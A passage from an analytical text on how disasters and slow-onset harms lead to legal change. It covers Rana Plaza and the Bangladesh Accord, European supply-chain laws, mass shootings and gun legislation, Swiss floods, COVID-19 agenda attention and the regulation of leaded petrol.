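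The study found only 12 clear cases of deregulation in two centuries. This does not necessarily contradict Coffee, because most of the erosion he describes takes the form of exemptions, delays and weak enforcement, which a count of major legal changes would largely miss.

Newspaper evidence from Britain and the United States is more encouraging about regulation. Toms (2019), in *Financial scandals*, measured how often the press mentioned fraud and found a lull from about 1940 to 1970, followed by a rebound. He gives some of the credit for the lull to auditing and financial reporting. The 26-country data show a similar dip, from 107 scandals in the 1930s to 23 in the 1940s and 69 in the 1960s. The war may explain the low figure for the 1940s, because it took up newspaper coverage, but it does not explain the lull in the two decades that followed.

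The dip followed a decade of heavy rule-making, so the laws of the 1930s may well have helped. But they cannot explain the whole pattern, because the rebound began around 1970, about ten years before American regulators started to loosen those laws. Toms attributes the rebound partly to the spread of complex international business groups, which auditors found harder to check.

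## The Rana Plaza collapse and reform across borders

Enron's executives and most of its investors and employees lived in the United States, where Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The workers who died in the Rana Plaza collapse in 2013 lived in Bangladesh, while many of the companies that sold the clothes they made had their headquarters and customers in Europe or North America and answered to lawmakers there.

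This separation weakens several of the pressures that turned earlier disasters into law. A seamstress in Dhaka can't vote in a German election, and an unsafe factory there doesn't endanger German voters. Bangladesh's parliament could regulate the factories, but clothing brought in about 84 per cent of the country's export earnings, and stricter rules might send orders to a cheaper country. Blame is also harder to assign, because a brand can blame the factory owner, the owner can blame the low prices the brand pays, and both can blame the officials who should have inspected the building.

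### The warnings and the earlier fire

Rana Plaza, a building in Savar, near Dhaka, housed five garment factories although it was approved only for commercial use. On April 23, 2013, people inside heard noises like explosions. An engineer found large cracks in the supporting columns and urged everyone to leave. The owner, Sohel Rana, who belonged to the youth wing of the ruling party, told journalists that only some plaster had broken. Garment workers came in the next morning, but the building's other workers did not. The building collapsed at about 8.45 a.m., killing 1,134 people and injuring about 2,500.

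Five months before the Rana Plaza collapse, a fire at the Tazreen Fashion factory, also on the outskirts of Dhaka, killed at least 117 people. It was the deadliest factory fire in Bangladesh's history and prompted many proposals, but no agreement as large as those that followed Rana Plaza. A government report attributed the fire to sabotage without saying who was responsible.

The collapse killed almost ten times as many people as the earlier fire, and the search for survivors kept it in the news for 19 days. The engineer's warning also made it hard to present the deaths as an accident. But the earlier fire was recent enough that it may have strengthened the response to the collapse. In an editorial quoted by New Labor Forum, *The New York Times* wrote that Rana Plaza "should play a similar galvanizing role" to the Triangle fire.

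Many journalists and campaigners blamed Western retailers. *Why were Western retailers blamed for the building collapse in Bangladesh?* (Jacobs and Singhal, 2017) objects that holding retailers directly responsible excuses factory owners and governments. The objection is fair about who caused the collapse, but campaigners also had to consider who could prevent the next one, and the retailers had money and influence over thousands of factories.

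### A contract between brands and unions

Campaigners had a proposal ready before the collapse. The Clean Clothes Campaign, a network of labour groups, says that Gap discussed a binding safety agreement in 2011 and contributed to its text. In October 2012, a month before the Tazreen fire, Gap decided to run its own programme instead. Talks with PVH, which owns Calvin Klein and Tommy Hilfiger, had begun in late 2011.

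Company-run programmes already had a poor record. An article published by the Boston Global Forum describes a factory in Pakistan that passed a private inspection a month before a fire killed about 300 workers behind locked doors.

Within about three weeks of the collapse, brands and unions agreed on the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. According to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*, the first signatories were 40 brands and retailers, two global union federations and eight Bangladeshi unions. By July 2015 the number of companies had risen to 220.

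The Accord's engineers inspected each factory that supplied a member company and published what they found. The factory then received a list of repairs with deadlines. Member companies had to make sure their suppliers could afford the repairs, and had to stop buying from any that refused to make them. Workers could report dangers through a complaints system.

Disputes went first to a committee with equal numbers of company and union representatives and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. Either side could appeal to an arbitrator, and courts in the company's home country could enforce the arbitrator's decision. A union could therefore hold a European retailer to promises about a building in Dhaka without any new law in either country. The two global unions brought two arbitration cases in 2016 and settled both, one for $2.3 million.

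Few American companies accepted these terms. Common Dreams (2013) counted only two American retailers in the Accord that October. Most of the others preferred the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which Gap, Walmart and other companies set up in July 2013. It eventually had 29 members and covered 600 to 700 factories with 1.21 million workers. The Alliance also inspected factories and trained workers, but its members made weaker commitments, particularly on paying for repairs. No union signed it, so unions had no contract to enforce.

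### Bangladesh's own rules

Bangladesh already had a building code and a labour act, both from 2006. *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2020) describes the existing safety rules as vague and poorly enforced. Inspectors announced their visits in advance and had up to three years to return after finding a violation.

In 2013 Bangladesh amended its labour law to require, among other things, that factories with at least 50 workers have a safety committee of workers and managers to assess risks and organise drills. J-PAL's *Foreign multinational enforcement of local workplace safety laws in Bangladesh* reports that in mid-2017 only 210 of the 1,549 factories under the government's supervision, or about 14 per cent, had a committee.

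Pay changed faster. In December 2013 the lowest minimum wage in the garment industry rose by 77 per cent, from 3,000 taka a month ($38) to 5,300 ($68). Workers had protested for 9,500 taka. The American Prospect (2015) describes the increase as an attempt to placate the workers and Western governments, though the old rate had been in place for three years and might have risen anyway.

Boudreau (2024), in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, tested whether foreign buyers could make the committee rule work. Of 84 Alliance factories, 41 chosen at random received training and monitoring in 2017, while the other 43 waited their turn. Near the end of the programme, 56 per cent of the first group had carried out a risk assessment, compared with 15 per cent of the second. The committees also became somewhat more effective, mostly in well-managed factories.

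The programme had no meaningful effect on productivity, employment or wages. Workers' job satisfaction fell, mainly in badly managed factories, perhaps because the training had raised expectations that those factories couldn't meet. The trial is good evidence that enforcement by buyers improves compliance with a neglected law. It can't show what the Alliance achieved overall, because both groups of factories were Alliance members.

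### Repairs and the handover

The Accord's original term was five years, and a transitional agreement extended it in 2018. The Daily Star reports that the Accord had to leave Bangladesh in May 2020 after a long legal battle. On June 1 a local body, the RMG (ready-made garments) Sustainability Council, took over the Accord's staff and inspections. Factory owners' associations sit on the council's board alongside brands and unions, so the industry now helps supervise itself.

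Companies were still bound by a contract after the handover. In 2021, brands and unions replaced that contract with the International Accord, under which companies meet their obligations in Bangladesh by taking part in the council's work. More than 175 companies joined its programmes in the first year, and the agreement provided for expansion to other countries.

The Alliance closed in 2018. According to The Financial Express' *Multinational renovation push after Rana plaza tragedy*, its factories had completed 90 per cent of their planned repairs and then moved to a national programme. That programme already covered other factories, most of which have since closed, according to industry insiders.

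On September 30, 2026, the International Accord had 248 member companies and covered 1,766 factories with 2.8 million workers in Bangladesh. Engineers had carried out 76,804 inspections. In June the RMG Sustainability Council (2026) had recorded 156,325 safety problems and confirmed repairs to 81 per cent of them. (The International Accord's website gives a much larger number of problems, 297,126, but the same percentage.)

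That leaves almost 30,000 problems, or about 17 per factory, more than thirteen years after the collapse. About two-fifths of the council's total came from later inspections, so a factory can repair everything on its first list and still have repairs to make. A percentage also gives the same weight to a missing sign and a weak column. The figures are therefore much better evidence of sustained work than of how far the risk of another collapse has fallen.

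### Effects on workers and trade

Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2023), in *The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers*, estimated the combined effect of the inspections, the higher minimum wage and buyers' greater reluctance to use subcontractors. They used six rounds of Bangladesh's labour force survey, from 2003 to 2016, and a method called triple difference:

effect = (G₁ − N₁) − (G₀ − N₀)

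G is the change in garment workers' pay or conditions after the collapse, and N is the change for other workers. The subscript 1 refers to the four districts with most of the export factories, and 0 to the rest of the country. Suppose garment wages rose by 25 per cent and other wages by 12 per cent in the export districts, compared with 8 and 5 per cent elsewhere. The estimated effect would be (25 − 12) − (8 − 5), or 10 percentage points. Subtracting the second difference removes changes that affected the garment industry everywhere, such as a general rise in demand for clothes.

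Wages rose by about 10 per cent and working conditions improved by 0.80 standard deviations. Nagashima (2024), in *国際的な監視圧力は製造業の労働環境を改善するか？*, a Japanese summary of the research, explains how both could improve. In a fully competitive labour market, employers would be expected to pay less as jobs became safer. But if a few large employers had been keeping wages artificially low, they could afford to improve both wages and conditions.

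The wage result depends on the comparison group. In their 2020 working paper, Bossavie and colleagues used the same surveys but compared garment workers with workers in industries that had followed similar trends before 2013. They found that women's wages had fallen by about 20 per cent by 2016. The published version replaces that result, but the size of the reversal is a reason to treat the pay findings with caution. Both versions found that working conditions improved, by 0.45 standard deviations in the earlier one.

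The index of conditions covers sick leave, maternity leave, injuries, harassment and dangers that workers reported. Most workers would not know whether a column was too weak, so the index is a poor measure of the structural hazard that destroyed Rana Plaza.

The evidence on jobs is more disputed. In *Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff*, Grier, Mahmood and Powell (2023) used a synthetic control, a combination of comparison cases weighted to resemble Bangladesh before the disaster. They estimate that the country had 33.3 per cent fewer garment factories by 2016, and 28.3 per cent fewer garment workers by 2017, than it would otherwise have had.

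Bossavie and colleagues, by contrast, found a drop in the number of registered factories in the industry's own figures, but no noticeable fall in total garment employment. The two findings are compatible if the workforce stopped growing. A workforce that stayed level from 2013 to 2017 would end up 28.3 per cent below one that grew by about 8.7 per cent a year, and the industry had grown faster than that on average since the early 1980s. But the estimate is only as accurate as its forecast of what would have happened without the disaster, and growth might have slowed anyway.

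Some of the missing factories were presumably unsafe ones that the reforms were meant to close. The missing jobs are still a loss, because before the collapse women in the garment industry earned roughly a quarter more than comparable women in other work.

Bangladesh's clothing exports kept growing after the collapse, and its share of the world total rose from 4.2 per cent in 2010 to 6.4 per cent in 2018. In *The effects of the Rana Plaza collapse on the sourcing choices*, Koenig and Poncet used monthly French customs records to compare retailers that campaigners and the media had linked to the building with other importers. The named retailers bought relatively less from Bangladesh and relatively more from four countries closer to France, although their total imports did not fall.

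*Social responsibility scandals and trade*, by the same two economists, found a similar pattern across countries. Imports from Bangladesh suffered in countries where campaigners had named domestic brands, and more so where there had been more campaigns. Public shaming evidently affected what companies did, though moving orders elsewhere does not help workers in Bangladesh.

Factories paid for most of the repairs themselves, while buyers kept pressing for lower prices. Preliminary research by the International Growth Centre (2025) found that factories that complied used more cost-saving and monitoring technology but improved the quality of their clothes less.

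### Laws in the buyers' countries

The Accord applied only to companies that chose to sign it. Campaigners in Europe also wanted laws requiring companies to carry out due diligence, which means looking for risks to people and the environment in their supply chains and acting on what they find. The United Nations had endorsed the principle in 2011, two years before the collapse, but did not make it binding on companies.

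France acted first. Rescuers found the labels of well-known brands among the bodies, and the French authorities met campaign groups soon afterwards, according to the interview *Nayla Ajaltouni of Éthique sur l'Étiquette says bad practices are back*. Modern Ghana reports that these groups and left-leaning politicians argued that large French companies shared responsibility for the deaths.

In 2014, campaigners took legal action against a supermarket chain, as RFI's *French supermarket to face charges one year after the Rana Plaza tragedy* (2014) reported. They had to rely on rules against misleading advertising because no law made the chain responsible for its suppliers' safety.

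Members of the National Assembly introduced the first duty of vigilance bills in November 2013, but parliament did not pass the law until February 2017. Large companies must publish and carry out a plan to prevent serious harm by their subsidiaries and regular suppliers. Courts can order a company to comply, and victims can sue, though they must prove that the company's failure caused their injury. The Constitutional Council removed the law's fines because the text defined companies' obligations too vaguely.

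Germany first asked companies to act voluntarily. In 2020 a government survey found that fewer than a fifth of large companies met the expected standard, and parliament passed a supply chain law the following year. The immediate argument for the law therefore came from an indicator, the survey result, rather than from a new disaster.

The German law remains in force, but ZDFheute's *Lieferkettengesetz unter Druck* reported in August 2026 that enforcement had almost stopped. The responsible department had filled 83 of its 101 posts, and only 38 people were working on supply chains. Two people were running its eight units. In an internal letter, the economics ministry welcomed the use of the department's staff for other work. Van Rinsum (2026) argues in *Aushöhlung des Lieferkettengesetzes* that the weakening began under a Green economics minister and continued under his conservative successor.

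The European Union adopted a due diligence directive in 2024 and began to narrow it before any company had to comply. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called Omnibus I. Two months later the EU postponed the first deadlines by a year, as White & Case's *Simplified, not abandoned* explains. Conservatives in the European Parliament relied on votes from parties to their right to approve the main changes in December 2025, and national governments agreed to them in February 2026.

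The revised directive applies only to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover. It also reduces companies' liability and possible fines (Exten-Wright, *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*, 2026). Member states have until July 26, 2028, to put it into national law (Latham &amp; Watkins, *EU Sustainability Omnibus Published in the Official Journal*, 2026).

In July 2026 Germany's governing parties agreed to adopt the EU's limits without additions. *Reformpaket der Koalition* (van Rinsum, 2026) puts the number of German companies still covered at about 150. The plan may be open to challenge because the directive contains a clause intended to stop countries from using it to weaken existing laws. By late August the German parliament had held a first debate on an earlier set of amendments but had not voted.

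| Law | Companies originally covered | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| French duty of vigilance law (2017) | At least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide | In force; France must align it with the EU directive by July 2028 |
| German supply chain law (2021) | At least 3,000 employees in Germany from 2023, and 1,000 from 2024 | In force in August but barely enforced; the government plans to limit it to about 150 companies |
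| EU due diligence directive (2024) | More than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover | Narrowed in March; no company has to comply yet |

A global treaty is further away. In September 2026 the German government was still calling for more negotiations on a UN agreement on business and human rights (Bundestag, *UN-Abkommen für Wirtschaft und Menschenrechte*, 2026).

### Why the brands moved first

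The Accord owes more to the collapse than any of the European laws do. Its basic design existed in 2011, but Gap had rejected it, and even the Tazreen fire did not bring in enough companies to start it. Forty companies signed within weeks of the Rana Plaza collapse. The French law is also clearly connected to the collapse, through the campaigners, the labels and the date of the first bills, but it needed a sympathetic parliamentary majority too. Germany and the EU legislated eight to eleven years after the collapse. Campaigners still used Rana Plaza as a symbol, but the French precedent, the UN principles and the failure of voluntary measures explain these later laws more directly.

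Brands could act quickly because they didn't need a majority to agree. Companies that disliked the Accord stayed out or joined the Alliance, whereas opponents of a bill remain in parliament and can delay or weaken it. The companies facing the most public anger were the ones asked to sign, and they could expect their suppliers to pay for most of the repairs. Factory owners were not included in the negotiations. A statute would also have covered companies with no connection to Rana Plaza and no famous label, which had less to fear from bad publicity and more reason to lobby against it.

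Legislators also had limited authority abroad. A French court can order a French company to write a better plan but can't send an inspector to Savar, whereas a buyer can make inspection a condition of its next order.

This power has limits. Bangladesh forced the Accord's office out of the country, and buyers can inspect only the factories they know they are using. Bossavie and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2015 more than half of Bangladesh's garment factories were unregistered subcontractors, many of them in shared buildings never designed for industry.

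## How often disasters change the law

The Triangle fire, thalidomide and Rana Plaza are well known partly because laws or binding agreements followed them. A factory fire in Newark four months before Triangle led to much less, and far fewer people remember it. Anyone who judges from famous cases will therefore overestimate the power of disasters to change the law. Choosing cases by the result one is trying to explain is called selection on the outcome.

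### What a fair test needs

Studying only the disasters that led to laws also hides which conditions matter. Suppose 100 comparable disasters occur, 10 lead to a law, and historians write only about those 10. In 8 of them, someone had a bill ready beforehand. These 10 cases can't show whether the bill mattered, however decisive it looks, because that depends on how many of the other 90 disasters also had one. If 72 did, a law followed 8 of 80 disasters with a bill and 2 of 20 without one, or 10 per cent of each group, so the bill made no difference. If only 18 did, a law followed 31 per cent of the disasters with a bill and 3 per cent of those without.

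A fair test of how often disasters change the law starts from a list of every event that meets a fixed definition, including events that led to no change. The 26-country study of corporate scandals did this by collecting data on scandals and regulations separately. Researchers must also decide what counts as a change in the law and how soon after the event it must come. They then need to compare the results with years that had no such event, because legislatures pass laws in those years too.

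### Mass shootings and state gun laws

The United States has enough mass shootings and separate legislatures to test whether disasters change the law. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) covers 169 shootings between 1989 and 2014. Each killed at least four people, at least three of whom were not relatives or partners of the killer. The paper also covers the 20,409 firearm bills that state legislators introduced from 1990 to 2014, about one in six of which became law. It compares the change in a state's firearm legislation after a shooting with the change in other states over the same period.

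A mass shooting increased the number of gun bills in the following year by 15 per cent, or about 2.4 bills in an average state. Each additional death added 2.3 per cent. Mass shootings caused 0.13 per cent of gun deaths, but each death in a mass shooting had roughly as much effect on the number of bills as 125 ordinary gun homicides. The figure of 125 is imprecise, and the two groups of victims also differed in other ways.

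The effect on laws depended on who controlled the legislature. In the year after a shooting, the number of new laws loosening gun restrictions more than doubled under Republicans, while laws passed under Democrats did not change significantly in either direction. After a shooting at Santa Fe High School, for example, Texas's Republican legislature expanded a programme that trains teachers to carry weapons. One Republican legislator argued that "what stops people with guns is other people with guns". In Stone's terms, his causal story was that the school lacked armed defenders.

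The study is less conclusive about laws that tighten restrictions. The researchers could include only the 37 per cent of laws that two people, after reading a summary of each, agreed had clearly tightened or loosened gun control. Shootings that killed ten or more people led to more tightening laws under both parties, but this result is based on just 11 observations. The method also can't detect a national response, because a shooting that made every state act equally would appear to have had no effect.

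Chen and Kappelman (2025), in *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?*, looked at individual legislators instead. They used votes on gun bills from 2011 to 2022 to place 14,585 state legislators on a scale from permissive to restrictive, then examined 90 whose districts were affected by one of 53 mass shootings. On average, these legislators' positions barely moved, and the data rule out an average shift of more than about a fifth of a standard deviation.

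The two studies fit together if shootings put guns on the agenda but change few minds, so that the majority passes what it already favoured. Party pressure may help keep positions fixed. A California Republican told Chen and Kappelman that party leaders had warned that speaking about gun control would cost a million dollars per tweet at the next election, though Chen and Kappelman could not confirm this. Exceptions attract attention because they are unusual. In the best-known one, two Connecticut Republicans who represented the area around Sandy Hook Elementary School backed a strict gun law after a gunman killed 26 people there in 2012.

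Gun policy divides the parties more than most subjects do, so these results may not apply to a technical issue such as drug testing. They may not hold for guns in the future either. Poliquin told UCLA Anderson Review that he expected supporters of stricter control to be better organised and better prepared with specific policies than they used to be.

### What Congress did after Columbine

After the 1999 Columbine shooting, Congress adopted only the few remedies it could easily enact, harsher penalties and money for school security. In *Guns, Hollywood, and School Safety*, Lawrence and Birkland (2004) compared news coverage of the shooting with legislative activity. Coverage and legislation both focused on gun control, but they differed substantially in how else they defined the problem. The gap widened when prominent politicians drew reporters' attention to subjects on which Congress was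 doing little.

Violent entertainment was one such subject. At a Senate hearing a few weeks after the shooting, Senator Sam Brownback expressed outrage at violent films, music and video games, but added, "This is not a legislative hearing" (Education Week, 1999).

Gun control failed even though there was a specific proposal. A friend had bought three of the killers' four guns at a gun show, where private sellers did not have to check buyers' backgrounds. Schildkraut and Hernandez's *Laws That Bit The Bullet* (2013) found that members of Congress had already introduced six bills on gun shows in the year before the shooting. They introduced four more within about two months after it, and none became law. Senator Kefauver's drug bill had also stalled before thalidomide, but his opponents were mainly companies and doctors. Opponents of gun control had the support of millions of voters, and Luca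 and colleagues cite research showing that gun-control groups had less than a tenth as many members as the National Rifle Association.

The Arkansas legislature found it easier to respond to a shooting that took place in Jonesboro a year before Columbine. Two boys aged 11 and 13 killed four pupils and a teacher, but they were too young to be tried as adults. Arkansas could close this gap in its law without restricting guns, and in 1999 it allowed murder charges against juveniles of any age, with safeguards for those who could not understand the trial. No other state changed its law in response, although most had already revised their rules on trying juveniles as adults.

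### Natural disasters in 85 countries

*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) tested whether natural disasters were followed by policy change. It used reports that 85 governments made under the Hyogo Framework for Action, a United Nations plan for reducing disaster risk. Governments scored their own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 activities, such as early warning. The researchers subtracted each country's average score for 2007–2011 from its average for 2011–2015. They compared this change with the number of disasters in the first period and the resulting deaths, economic losses and people affected, each measured relative to the country's own long-term average.

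About three-quarters of the countries reported progress, but those with more frequent or severe disasters did not progress more. The relationship was very weak and, if anything, slightly negative, regardless of a country's income, its starting score or the type of disaster.

Severe disasters could in theory weaken policy. Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet (2026), in *Focusing Attention, Defocusing Policy*, present a model of climate policy in which a disaster makes voters more worried about future damage but also destroys output, leaving less money to reduce emissions. If the loss of output has the larger effect, a severe disaster leads to weaker policy than a moderate one, even though more people want action. The slightly negative results in the 85 countries are compatible with this idea but too weak to support it.

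The 85-country study is stronger evidence that disasters do not generally improve a government's whole approach to risk than that they rarely produce laws. A full point of progress on one of the 22 activities changes the overall score by only about 0.05, so a country could pass an important earthquake law and its score would hardly change. Many of the disasters were also small. Australia, for example, counted as badly hit with 21 deaths because that was almost three times its long-term average. Governments also graded themselves, although they gained no money from a high score.

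### One accident, several nuclear policies

Japan illustrates the problem with the scores. Its economic losses in 2007–2011 were 3.4 times the long-term average, mainly because of the March 2011 earthquake and tsunami, which caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Japan reported no change in its overall score, yet it replaced its nuclear regulator in 2012. Chile also suffered unusually large losses and reported the second-largest improvement.

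Birkland observes that the Fukushima accident revived the debate over nuclear power in both Europe and the United States, but that countries reached different conclusions. Angela Merkel's government had extended the operating lives of Germany's reactors only months before the accident. Afterward it shut the oldest ones, and that summer parliament voted to close the rest by the end of 2022. Britain kept its plans for new reactors, and the American regulator approved two in Georgia in February 2012.

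The Fukushima accident can't explain these differences, since it was the same for all three countries and far from each of them. Germany had a strong anti-nuclear movement and had already adopted a phase-out in 2002, so Merkel could return to an existing policy. An important state election was also due two weeks after the accident. In Kingdon's terms, Germany had both a solution and favourable politics. Three countries are too few to show whether the solution or the politics mattered more.

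### Thirteen Swiss floods

In *Under which conditions do extreme events support a paradigm shift?*, Glaus, Gavilano and Ingold (2024) identified 13 major floods in Switzerland between 1848 and 2020, based on their rarity, danger, extent and cost. They found that three of these floods had helped to cause a fundamental change in flood policy.

| Flood | Deaths | Damage (Swiss francs, adjusted) | Change in policy |
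|---|---|---|---|
| 1868 | 50 | 1.4 billion | National control of river engineering |
| 1987 | 8 | 1.3 billion | A 1991 act that put land-use planning ahead of engineering works |
| 2005 | 6 | 2.8 billion | Better warnings and coordination between different areas of policy |

Swiss flood policy changed fundamentally only three times in the whole period, each time after one of the 13 floods. Some of the other ten floods led to smaller reforms. Neither deaths nor news coverage reliably predicted which floods would lead to fundamental change. A flood in 1910 killed 27 people but led only to minor adjustments, while the law changed after the 1987 flood even though newspapers paid it little attention.

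Glaus and colleagues conclude that a flood changes policy only when the damage is heavy and organised groups or individuals already favour change. Before 1868, for example, the Swiss Forestry Association had linked flooding to deforestation. But the three floods that changed policy were also the three costliest after adjusting for rising wages, so damage alone could explain the pattern. The case for a second condition is stronger if that adjustment is unreliable, because the floods of 1868 and 1876 each cost about 14 million francs in the money of the time.

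It is also hard to tell which flood caused which reform. The study credits the 1868 flood with a shift that the government completed with an 1877 act, a year after the next major flood. It credits the 2005 flood with a shift that had begun in the late 1990s.

### Whether events accumulate

Several floods may have contributed to the same reform in Switzerland. Major floods in 1993, 1999 and 2000 all showed that rivers needed more room, and the 2005 flood reinforced a policy that was already changing. A study of the 2005 flood alone would miss the earlier ones.

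Policy ideas, like political pressure, can accumulate from one disaster to the next. Warnement (2015), in *Defining, Explaining and Testing the Role of Focusing Events in Policy Change*, gives the example of aviation security. The bombing of Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 and the explosion of TWA flight 800 in 1996 prompted debates about security measures, so Congress could adopt many of them quickly after September 11, 2001. The TWA explosion turned out to be an accident, but it had looked enough like the Lockerbie bombing to revive the debate.

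The 85-country study found no sign that more frequent disasters led to better policy. This casts doubt on the simple idea that each disaster brings reform closer. But the study counted disasters over about five years, while the Swiss and aviation examples took a decade or more. Frequent disasters may also use up the money and staff that reform requires. Whether repeated disasters add up to reform probably depends on whether someone keeps promoting the proposals between them.

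### Which conditions matter

Estimates of how often disasters change the law depend on which events and legal changes researchers count. The evidence on what makes a legal change more likely is uneven.

| Condition | Evidence for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A majority that already wants the change | Republican legislatures loosened gun laws after shootings | Gun policy is unusually partisan |
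| Organised supporters | Swiss flood reforms; the stronger American programme for earthquakes than for hurricanes | Few cases, which also differ in other ways |
| A ready proposal | The 1962 American drug law; the Bangladesh Accord | The gun-show bills failed after Columbine |
| Power to adopt the remedy | Arkansas could change its juvenile law, while Congress does not run schools | Mostly individual cases |
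| Severe harm | Deadlier shootings led to more bills; the costliest Swiss floods changed policy | No relationship across 85 countries |
| Heavy news coverage | More coverage of a shooting went with more gun bills | The 1987 Swiss flood changed the law without it |

The first condition has the best support because it comes from a large test that included shootings with no legislative result. Even that test gives clear evidence for only one party and one direction of change. Most of the other conditions are based on small samples or on cases whose outcome researchers already knew. The conditions also tend to occur together, because organised supporters write proposals and help to elect sympathetic majorities, so a successful reform will often have all three. To separate their effects, researchers would have to take a full list of events and record who was organised, what they had drafted and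 who held power the day before each event.

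## How slow harms reach the agenda without an event

Slow-onset harms build up over years with no single moment at which they become visible, so even a complete list of disasters would leave them out. Lead pollution from petrol was one example. Refiners had added lead to petrol since the 1920s to stop engines from knocking. In the early 1970s American vehicles released about 200,000 tons of lead a year, mostly in cities, and their exhaust left it in the dirt and dust that young children swallowed.

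Slow harms do not meet Birkland's definition of a focusing event. They have no moment of discovery, so specialists and companies often know about them long before the public does. The victims are scattered and may not know they have anything in common. Bellinger and Bellinger add that childhood lead poisoning mostly affected families with little money or political influence, which encouraged people to blame the victims.

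Baselines also shift, because people judge a condition by what they are used to. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, recall that nearly all American children once had more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. Researchers therefore had no low-exposure group for comparison, and could not identify the effects of lower levels until the country began removing lead from petrol.

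A slow harm usually has several possible causes. Children were exposed to lead from swallowed paint flakes as well as from petrol, and many health officials feared that a campaign against leaded petrol would take money and attention away from lead paint.

### Creeping crises

In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020) call some of these threats "creeping crises". They define a creeping crisis as a threat to widely shared values or life-sustaining systems that develops over time and space, with smaller incidents that foreshadow it. Their definition also includes varying attention and a partial or inadequate response from authorities. A creeping crisis differs from a chronic problem such as poverty because it is new and uncertain, and could still alarm a whole society.

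The warning incidents do not necessarily help. If officials deal well with one, people may stop paying attention while the underlying threat keeps growing. Politicians who raise the alarm late may also draw attention to their own earlier neglect. Sometimes people know about the threat but accept it because they depend on whatever causes it. Boin and colleagues cite cheap antibiotics and fossil-fuel cars as examples.

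Their definition of a creeping crisis requires an inadequate response, so it excludes slow threats that governments dealt with in time. Researchers therefore can't use a list of creeping crises to find out how often governments neglect slow threats. Birkland avoided a similar problem by calling his events "potential" focusing events.

### What COVID-19 did to the agenda

Boin and colleagues count COVID-19 as a creeping crisis, although it spread in months rather than decades. DeLeo and colleagues measured how much attention it attracted compared with earlier outbreaks. For each of the 103 quarters from early 1995 to the autumn of 2020, they counted references to five diseases in the *Congressional Record*, which reports what members say in Congress, and in the *New York Times*. They then related these counts to the number of human cases in six outbreaks or groups of outbreaks:

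log(expected references) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₆x₆

Each x is the number of cases in one outbreak, measured in standard deviations, so an increase of one standard deviation multiplies the expected number of references by e to the power of b. The table lists these multipliers for the four outbreaks with a statistically significant effect on at least one of the two counts.

| Outbreak | One standard deviation | *Congressional Record* | *New York Times* |
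|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 1,729,032 cases | × 2.0 | × 29.8 |
| SARS | 685 cases | × 1.2 (borderline) | × 1.4 |
| Ebola, 2014 | 1,526 cases | × 1.1 (not significant) | × 1.5 |
| Avian influenza | 8 cases | × 1.4 | × 1.2 (not significant) |

DeLeo and colleagues report that COVID-19 increased references by almost 70 per cent in Congress and more than 300 per cent in the newspaper. They seem to have read the coefficients, 0.706 and 3.394, directly as percentages, which is roughly right only for small values. On the standard reading, references doubled in Congress and rose about thirtyfold in the newspaper. The estimates rely on only three calendar quarters of COVID-19 data.

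Attention depended on more than the number of people who fell ill. Eight more cases of avian influenza were associated with over a third more references in Congress, probably because officials feared that the virus would start to spread easily between people.

DeLeo and colleagues checked COVID-19 against four criteria for a focusing event and found that it fully met only one, harm, yet it dominated the agenda. But the laws that Congress passed in the first months mostly paid for relief, testing and treatment, and none aimed to prevent another pandemic. Those laws may be weak evidence about slow harms in general, since Congress was still dealing with the emergency.

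DeLeo and colleagues conclude that indicators and focusing events are two ends of a continuum. They classify events by how fast cases accumulate and how long effects last.

| | Short: weeks to a couple of months | Long: several months to more than a year |
|---|---|---|
| **Rapid accumulation** | SARS in 2003: a burst of attention that soon faded | COVID-19: several policy windows, used mainly for relief |
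| **Gradual accumulation** | Ebola outbreaks of the 1990s and 2000s: little attention from American lawmakers | Avian influenza: time to prepare before a pandemic |

Avian influenza is the encouraging example, because American policymakers reconsidered how they would manage a health emergency and who would be liable for harm from vaccines, even though the disease never infected more than 120 people in a year. But they were preparing for a sudden catastrophe they could easily imagine. All four examples are infectious diseases, and "gradual" here means over several months or years. Lead, by contrast, accumulated for half a century, and nobody expected it to cause a sudden epidemic.

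### Leaded petrol and the power of an indicator

Leaded petrol produced a potential focusing event in the 1920s, when workers handling the additive at a refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, developed severe psychiatric and neurological symptoms. Angrand, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, report that 80 per cent of those affected had convulsions and five died. Production stopped briefly and then resumed. The industry blamed the workers for careless practices, and the deaths gave little indication of the danger to people who only breathed exhaust fumes.

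For the next fifty years the oil and lead industries prevented any federal limit. They paid for most of the research on lead and could restrict its publication, so nearly all the relevant studies favoured them. This changed after 1970, when the Clean Air Act and the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave the federal government clear authority over such hazards. The agency assigned the rule on leaded petrol to Bridbord and Hanson, two young officials who had joined in 1971. In their account, colleagues left them alone because almost nobody expected them to succeed.

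The EPA's first proposal, in February 1972, relied on a statistical relationship between lead in the air and lead in blood. Critics found weaknesses in the data, so the agency built a new case on the higher levels of lead in dirt and dust near busy roads. Then the Arab oil embargo of 1973 caused a petrol shortage, which made it harder to deal with the slow harm from lead. Senior executives told Bridbord and Hanson that removing lead was now politically impossible, because refiners would need more oil to make the same amount of petrol.

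An environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, ended the delay by going to court. In October 1973 the court gave the EPA 30 days to decide whether to regulate lead for health reasons, and the agency issued its rule on December 6. Manufacturers persuaded a court to set the rule aside in 1975, but the full appeals court restored it the next year. The first health-based federal limit came 51 years after leaded petrol went on sale.

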